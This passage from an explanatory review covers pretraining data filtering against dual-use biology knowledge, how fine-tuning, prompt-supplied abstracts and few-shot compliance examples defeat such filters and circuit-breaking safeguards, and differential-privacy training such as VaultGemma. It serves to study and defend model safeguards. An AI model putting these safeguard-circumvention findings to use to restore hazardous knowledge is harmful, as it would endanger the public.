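The most detailed public test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of English web text followed by 50 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and instructions. They wanted the models to know little about topics related to biological threats, and built a filter with two stages:

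1. A blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on dual-use biology. After removing terms that were also common in ordinary biology, the researchers had 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A classifier. A smaller model, trained on labelled examples, reads each flagged document and decides whether to remove it.

The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the web text and 9.36% of the later mixture. The weak version treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the later mixture, where it removes 4.96%. The researchers made up for the removed text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even using both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the training computation.

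### What the filtered models knew

To measure the models' knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second version, the model never sees the four options together, and the researchers check which one it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on either version.

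| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they scored well above chance, perhaps because they had learned tricks for eliminating wrong options. General performance hardly suffered. The weak filter's average was higher, but nearly all of the increase came from a single reading comprehension test, so it is not good evidence that filtering helps.

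The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. Larger models trained on more data acquire more knowledge, so these results can't establish how much they would still have if their training data were filtered.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with the benchmark's collection of 24,453 dual-use papers. They trained the model for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in the original training.

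For comparison, they added safeguards to the unfiltered model after training. Circuit breaking trains small added matrices to scramble the model's internal activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. A variant also trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances of those activations. Before any tampering, these safeguards did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the other version. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards.

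Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The company could therefore disable a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident if it fine-tuned on its customers' messages.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing time, provided the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may be the real obstacle. Developing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than the text they used as a stand-in. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured how good the text would need to be.

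For some models, the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Most of the relevant sequences are public. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored average performance on viral proteins to the level of an unfiltered model, and it cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

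Resistance also depends on what counts as recovery. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most heavily medical documents, 20% of the corpus. It then measured how much medical text the filtered model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel and about 3,000 times less than the 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack. The models and subjects differ, but the different measures of recovery probably explain much of the gap. A model may soon learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes them easier to predict, without learning enough facts to answer questions.

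Glarou and Jaggi also tried adding a second defence. During pretraining, they periodically used some of the removed documents to train the model not to predict medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, which is about twenty times as much but still not a lot of text.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering removes information from a model's training data, but the model can still use that information if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on abstracts of dual-use papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A chatbot that can search the web could similarly find information that was filtered out of its training data.

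Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstract, and combining it with filtering gave the best results across the whole range of attacks. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers also tried training filtered models on deliberately false biology, but this brought no clear improvement and sometimes raised the models' scores.

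A model adds little by repeating an answer that the user could find with one search. It may add more when a task requires combining many sources, which these questions did not test. The weakness can even be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could let vetted researchers consult a restricted database through the model and give everyone else the same model without the database.

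### How many documents a filter gets wrong

Even a very accurate filter makes a large number of mistakes on a web corpus. Let $N$ be the number of documents, $h$ the share that are hazardous, $m$ the share of those that the filter misses, and $r$ the share of all documents that it removes. Then

$$\text{hazardous documents left}=Nhm,\qquad \text{harmless documents lost}=N\,[\,r-h(1-m)\,].$$

O'Brien and colleagues give most of the inputs. Their web corpus had 409,935,485 documents, the strong filter removed 8.42% of them, and the blocklist missed about 2% of the relevant documents in tests. They don't report how common such documents were in the corpus, so the values of $h$ below are illustrative. For $h$ = 0.1%,

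$$409{,}935{,}485\times 0.001\times 0.02\approx 8{,}200$$

hazardous documents remain, and the filter removes

$$409{,}935{,}485\times(0.0842-0.00098)\approx 34.1\text{ million}$$

harmless ones.

| Assumed hazardous share | Hazardous documents | Left in the corpus | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41,000 | 820 | 34.5 million |
| 0.1% | 410,000 | 8,200 | 34.1 million |
| 1% | 4.1 million | 82,000 | 30.5 million |

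In the middle row, only about one removed document in 86 is hazardous. On the researchers' test sets, between 44% and 58% of the flagged documents were relevant. The proportions differ because hazardous documents are assumed to be rare on the web, whereas they made up more than a third of the larger test set. Most of the text a filter removes from a real corpus can therefore be harmless, even if the filter looks precise on a balanced test.

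The 2% miss rate is probably optimistic too, because the blocklist's terms and much of the test set came from scientific papers, and a forum post might describe the same method in everyday words. If the filter missed 20%, the middle row would have 82,000 hazardous documents left. "Hazardous" is a loose label, since the documents cover dual-use biology and few are likely to contain instructions for a weapon.

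Real audits find similar problems. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a classifier that marked 4.7% of the documents in a corpus as harmful. Relabelling 975 of the cases it rated most severe confirmed only 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The false alarms included safety data sheets, source code and spam. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it didn't measure how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

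In *Deep Ignorance*, removing 34 million harmless documents did little damage to general performance, and the models did no better than guessing on the harder test despite any hazardous documents that remained. Whether a filter is good enough therefore depends on how much a model learns from the hazardous documents the filter misses, not just on how many errors the filter makes.

### Missed passages and larger models

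A short passage can affect what a model learns even when most of the document around it is harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from sentences quoted in a few of the English pages it was trained on. They therefore removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each page.

They measured the effect by how much training computation an unfiltered model needed to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation, or about 1/30 when they removed whole documents instead. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Labelling errors weakened the filter considerably, and the first few errors did the most damage. Removing more text than seemed necessary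 made up for a poor classifier, but it weakened the model's other abilities somewhat.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtering had a greater effect on larger models. However, the effect is not always harder to reverse in larger models. Reversing it became harder as the protein models grew, but in Glarou and Jaggi's tests, reversing document filtering took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens of medical text at every model size.

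All of these models are small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more thorough filtering. Developers of frontier models can't answer that question by extrapolating from results at 7 billion parameters.

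### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from documents that are individually harmless. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that language models can infer underlying structure from scattered training data and describe it in words. No filter that judges one document at a time can rule this out. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way in practice.

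The protein experiments offer some evidence. Maiwald and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral ones. The correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the measured effects rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. On a separate set of tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

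Permitted data can restore part of a filtered ability, though the unfiltered model gained more from the same training and stayed well ahead. In another test, removing some virus families from the data had little effect on how well the model handled the others. These models seem to depend heavily on examples from the family in question, which suggests that filtering out a whole family can be effective. Language models train on explanations as well as examples, so they may be better at filling gaps.

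### What developers disclose

Anthropic tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that it reduced accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25%:

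$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%.$$

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved 42% on multiple choice. Both figures come from models that knew fairly little without a filter. Anthropic also took its questions from WMDP, and someone who always chose the longest answer on the original biology questions would score higher than its unfiltered model did. A difference of 2.9 points in that range is weak evidence about dangerous knowledge.

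Chen and colleagues also show that a classifier's test score can be misleading. They had no labelled documents, so they used language models to write harmful and harmless ones. The classifier that did best on these needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The resulting filter slightly increased the model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents.

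OpenAI reported a less encouraging result for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused an older model's filters for weapons-related content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But the comparison tests the effect of the halving, and a model trained on half of a large biology dataset can still learn most of what is in it. The two models probably also differed in other ways.

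Few developers publish even this much. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In 2026 Casper and colleagues found that model documentation still often omits how much data was filtered and how much computation the filtering took. Makers of biological models tend to be more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

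The company choosing a base model therefore often can't tell a thorough filter from a superficial one. It can run tests such as WMDP itself, but a low score doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning.

### The case for keeping some harmful text

Some researchers argue that removing harmful text can make a model less safe, because a model trained without examples of abuse or hate may not recognise them, and so can't learn to avoid them. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which pretraining on less toxic text made models less toxic, but also made it harder to train them to respond properly to toxic requests.

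O'Brien and colleagues discuss two of these studies, Maini et al. (2025, separate from the TOFU work) and Li et al. (2025). In both, the researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with adversarial prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini et al. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. It was much more likely to comply with a harmful request when the prompt began with examples of compliance.

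They suggest that the two sets of results differ because the filters had different targets. Being rude and agreeing to bad requests are tendencies that require no rare information. Ordinary text contains plenty of insults and helpful answers, so deleting the worst pages doesn't remove the ability. A laboratory method consists of precise facts that appear in few documents, and a model that never saw them can't provide them just by becoming more compliant. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, but add that filtering has also failed for some very narrow scientific topics, and that its value is unclear where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in hacking and computer security.

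Even for factual knowledge, a developer may want the model to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models can learn to do this by training theirs to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

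They think the first model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic. That would also explain why their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out two dangerous subjects might struggle to make the model treat them differently, for example by refusing one and discussing the other cautiously.

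The case for including harmful data in training is therefore fairly strong for toxic text but weak for specialised knowledge. Experiments with small models, using a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, suggest that a model can learn to refuse questions about a weapon without being trained on how to build it.

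## Ways to train with less reliance on the assumption

Pretraining filters check, imperfectly, for material that is dangerous to learn instead of assuming a corpus has none. Most of the alternatives below address a different assumption, that using the data harms nobody's privacy. They make that assumption unnecessary, limit it to less data, or replace it with something easier to verify. None of them does much about tampering.

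### Pretraining with differential privacy

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with DP-SGD from the first step. It used the same 13-trillion-token data mixture as Gemma 2, which was trained without differential privacy, and its privacy guarantee was ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. This guarantee removes the need to assume that text appearing in only one training record was harmless to use.

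The cost begins with computation. Because DP-SGD divides its noise by the group size $B$, larger groups leave less noise in each update. Google used enormous groups of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. Over 100,000 steps the model processed

$$100{,}000\times 518{,}000\times 1{,}024\approx 53\text{ trillion tokens,}$$

or about four passes through the data. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need only 20 billion, though developers often train small models for much longer than that. Google based the plan on Mckenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. A key finding of that work was that DP training calls for a much smaller model and much larger groups than ordinary training. Raising ε alone soon stops helping unless the developer also adds computation or data.

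The second cost is what the model can do.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google puts this at roughly five years behind ordinary models. DP may not explain the whole gap to Gemma 3, which also had a newer architecture and training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* adds a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which shares VaultGemma's data but is twice the size. Each model wrote encyclopedia articles from their titles, and an automated checker compared the claims with the real Wikipedia articles. On science topics, the checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although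 its training had ended before anyone wrote those articles, and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. (VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 on articles about AI, with 43.2% against 27.7%.)

Some of this loss is hard to avoid because DP hides whatever only a few records contain, whether that is a patient's diagnosis or an obscure fact about malaria drugs.

In return, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorisation. In the standard extraction test on about a million training passages, it never produced the true continuation, exactly or with small changes. Gemma 2, trained with a similar recipe, did memorise detectable amounts, so the newer recipes behind Gemma 3's low memorisation rates can't explain the result.

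### What VaultGemma's guarantee leaves out

The privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together. According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma, if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model answers almost as if it had never trained on that sequence, but it can generally learn a fact that appears in many.

Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. If Peter W.'s report were one of those documents, its combined budget could be as high as ε = 14, which allows a factor of 1.2 million. Developers usually can't match web data to users, but the announcement says that where they can match data to users, protecting all of a user's data together would be better.

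The value of δ is also less strict than it looks. It should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, but thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly larger than that. At worst, the definition permits one or two sequences to be exposed outright. This is unlikely to describe the real risk, because DP-SGD doesn't work by occasionally publishing a record. Still, Google would have had to report a larger ε for the same training run if it had used a much smaller δ.

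The guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. Google reused one that it had built without DP for earlier models. Its 256,000 entries are mostly common strings, so it is unlikely to contain a secret.

VaultGemma still relies on the claims about tampering and danger. At ε = 2, its guarantee limits the effect of one poisoned sequence but gives no useful bound for a few hundred. The model may also learn a dangerous method if many pages describe it, as it would any other common fact.

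Users must also trust that Google ran the algorithm correctly. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software library Google used, warns that the parts of a DP training system have to fit together tightly, and that existing training libraries make this hard to implement and audit. It mentions DP fine-tuning of models with many billions of parameters, but its only example of DP pretraining is VaultGemma. No larger DP-pretrained language model appears to have followed by late 2026. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) cites VaultGemma as the first DP-pretrained model of its size, but fine-tunes a large pretrained code model for its own work.

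### Starting with a small public dataset

A compromise is to pretrain briefly without DP on a small public dataset and continue with DP on everything else. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, first worked out why DP noise slows pretraining so much more than fine-tuning. With the best learning rate, the expected improvement in the loss from one step, per example used, is approximately

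$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\|G\|^4}{B\,G^{\top}HG+\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\dfrac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{Bc^2}}.$$

Here $G$ is the true average gradient, $\Sigma$ measures how much gradients vary between examples, and $c$ is the average factor by which clipping shrinks them. $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and its trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ measures how sharply the loss curves overall. The last term in the denominator comes only from the DP noise, and the larger it is, the less the model learns from each example. Larger groups shrink it but increase the first term, so there is a best group size.

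When Bu and colleagues measured these terms in an image model, the curvature rose within the first five passes through the data and stayed high until about the fortieth. During fine-tuning, it fell quickly. Noise therefore hurts training most early in pretraining, and starting on public data gets the model past that stage.

With 10% of the data public, the model reached 41.5% accuracy at ε = 8 on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. After ordinary fine-tuning for other tasks, it did about as well as models pretrained without DP.

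The developer still needs all four claims to hold for the public tenth, and the claims about tampering and danger to hold for the rest. But a tenth of a corpus is easier to inspect, and the developer can choose it for that purpose. These results are for images, and 10% of a 13-trillion-token text corpus would still be 1.3 trillion tokens, far more than anyone could read.

### Openly licensed text

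Developers can also choose text whose owners allow others to reuse it. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including scientific papers, old books, court decisions, code, wikis and transcribed videos. They trained the Comma models on it.

A dataset's stated licence was not enough to establish permission. People often repost someone else's work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". An open licence on a whole collection also doesn't establish how the individual documents in it are licensed. The team left out several popular sources for such reasons. For ordinary web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand.

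Training only on openly licensed text reduced performance moderately. Comma, with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, beat models trained with similar amounts of compute on more than half of the benchmarks. It was weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies. Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which no openly licensed corpus could supply without heavy repetition. Even the 2-trillion-token version of Comma was trained on some sources up to 16 times. Repetition encourages memorisation, so a model trained on a smaller, cleaner corpus can be more likely to reproduce its text.

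Tramèr and colleagues asked whether a model trained only on curated or consented text could be as useful as one trained on the open web. Comma's results suggest that it can be at the scale of early Llama models, but the question is still open for larger models.

A licence establishes that the copyright holder permits reuse. This supports the consent argument better than accessibility alone does, at least for people who wrote the text and chose its licence. But the text often describes people other than the copyright holder. US court decisions are in the public domain, so anyone can copy them, yet they can describe divorces, illnesses and crimes in detail. The Common Pile also contains two decades of chat logs from the Ubuntu software community. Before training, Kandpal and colleagues automatically replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but this left names, street addresses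 and what people said about each other.

An open licence also doesn't show that a page is honest, because a saboteur owns the copyright in his own poisoned page and can license it like anyone else. Checking domains by hand leaves fewer places to plant such a page, but the corpus includes Wikipedia's official copies, which attackers could poison with a well-timed edit. An open licence doesn't rule out dangerous material either, since a paper on dual-use biology may carry the same licence as one on pollination. The practical advantage of open licensing is that Kandpal and colleagues could legally publish the whole corpus, so outsiders can search it for private details, poisoned pages and dangerous material.

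### Using private data to choose public data

With so much less text available, choosing the right part of it matters more. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, use the private data to decide how much of each public source to pretrain on:

1. Train a small model on each public source.
2. Set aside part of the private data, and use it with DP to find the weighted combination of these models that predicts it best.
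3. Pretrain a new model on the public sources in those proportions.
4. Fine-tune it with DP on the rest of the private data.

Step 2 needs DP because the usual proof assumes that the starting weights don't depend on the private data, and here they do. An audit showed a privacy loss of up to ε = 5.6 without noise in that step and up to 0.131 with it. Since steps 2 and 4 use different people's data, the total privacy budget is the larger of the two steps' budgets, not their sum.

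Their private data were emails from 148 Enron employees, and they treated everything one employee had sent as a single record. At ε = 1, using all the Common Pile sources equally gave a perplexity of 19.9, and choosing the mixture lowered it to 16.8. They also improved the classification of chest X-rays.

The method makes public data more useful but no safer. In the X-ray experiments, the "public" sources were two other collections of chest X-rays, which also came from patients. The paper's "one end-to-end privacy guarantee" covers only the patients in the dataset that the researchers designated as sensitive.

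### Artificial public data for tables

For tables of records, such as a hospital's admissions, there may be no suitable public data. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, mention a private release of Israel's birth registry whose designers found only one open birth dataset in the world to test their settings on. The paper proposes using surrogate public data instead. A language model receives the names, types and permitted ranges of a table's columns, but none of its records. The model then writes either plausible rows or a program that generates them from likely relationships, such as premature babies weighing less.

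Pretraining on such rows substantially improved DP classifiers, especially when the private dataset was small. The rows were less useful for choosing training settings, and gave mixed results for predicting how much accuracy a classifier would lose under a given privacy budget.

No real patient's record has to enter the public dataset directly, but the trust assumption now applies to the language model that wrote it. Hod and colleagues used commercial models such as GPT-4o, whose training data is undisclosed. If the model has memorised a published copy of the table, its artificial rows may include real people's records. The researchers tested for this and designed their experiments to limit it, but a hospital would have to repeat the check for its own table.

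The assumption enters the mathematics through their definition of "public." A dataset counts as public if using it consumes none of the privacy budget *for a given sensitive dataset*. By that definition, a stolen medical archive is public when the records being protected are someone else's.

### The case for keeping public pretraining

Developers could give up public pretraining for sensitive work without losing much if it helped only when the private task resembled the web. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Setlur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a version of CLIP, the image model described earlier, on three tasks it could not already do well: detecting tumours in tissue images and classifying two sets of satellite pictures. Without further training, its accuracy was at chance on the tumours (51.2% with two classes) and on one satellite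 set (1.6% with 62 classes).

Training only a final layer with DP on the pretrained features still beat DP training from scratch on all three tasks, by up to 67% on the satellite pictures and up to 4% on the tumours. Training from scratch at small ε reached only about 10% accuracy on either satellite task. Together with the earlier results on retinal scans and X-rays, these results make it hard to argue that public pretraining merely reuses answers the model has already learned.

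Thaker and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. In it, every task, public or private, is a linear regression with $d$ weights, and the right weights for all tasks lie in the same $k$-dimensional subspace, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$. The subspace can be learned from public data even if that data gives no information about where in the subspace the private task's weights lie. Only $k$ numbers then have to be learned from the private data.

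This matters more under DP because the noise grows with the number of dimensions. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ in each of $d$ directions has a typical length of $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$. CLIP's feature lists have 512 entries here, so if 16 directions were enough, the noise would be $\sqrt{512/16}\approx 5.7$ times smaller. They prove that the error then depends on $k$, the number of directions kept, instead of $d$, with an added term for mistakes in estimating the subspace. They also prove that no method confined to a fixed estimate of the subspace can do better.

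The theorem assumes that the shared subspace exists. If the information that distinguishes a rare disease lies outside that subspace, the public features discard it before private training begins. The satellite tasks may also differ less from the model's pretraining data than they seem to. That dataset, LAION-2B, contains about 600,000 satellite and aerial images, although they make up only 0.03% of it.

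LAION-2B is also a subset of LAION-5B, which its makers withdrew because it linked to child abuse images. The experiments are good evidence that public pretraining is useful, but a useful corpus may still be unsafe to use. In a smaller test, features learned from only 14 million images were worse than those from LAION-2B but still beat private training from scratch on every task. That supports a better compromise of keeping some public pretraining but choosing the data much more carefully.

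### Stating a guarantee accurately

Readers need to know what a privacy guarantee covers, whichever method a developer uses. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its final advice on this, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody could ever be re-identified from a database, and notes that a lack of standards can make differential privacy (DP) harder to use well. The guidelines organise the factors to consider into a "differential privacy pyramid" and list "privacy hazards", which are common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. Fine-tuning an unexamined base model with DP and calling the result private would fit that description.

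According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the privacy unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. The title of *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes privacy for medical dialogue systems as "end-to-end", but the default unit is one training example rather than one patient. The paper acknowledges that hospitals may need to protect whole conversations or patients.

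Five items would prevent most misunderstandings. The right-hand column describes the company that fine-tuned GPT-2 and promised Peter W. privacy, assuming the company protected each customer's messages together.

| What to state | VaultGemma | The company's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | The pretraining text, but not the data used to build the tokenizer | Customers' messages |
| Privacy unit | One 1,024-token sequence, with repeats counted separately | All of one customer's messages |
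| ε and δ | At most 2 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.1 and 10⁻¹² |
| Source of the base model | None, since Google trained it from scratch | GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages without DP |
| Known overlap | Some documents sampled up to seven times | Not checked |

The company's original claim was, in effect, "This chatbot preserves your privacy." An accurate version would be longer:

> We trained this chatbot on our customers' messages with differential privacy (ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻¹²). Including all of your messages makes any result of that training at most 11% more likely, apart from a negligible allowance for failure. We started from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages without this protection. We have not checked whether those pages contained your personal details. If they did, the chatbot may reveal them.

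A company whose supplier won't disclose the pretraining data can't complete the last row of the table. It should write "unknown" there, because customers may take a blank to mean there is no overlap.
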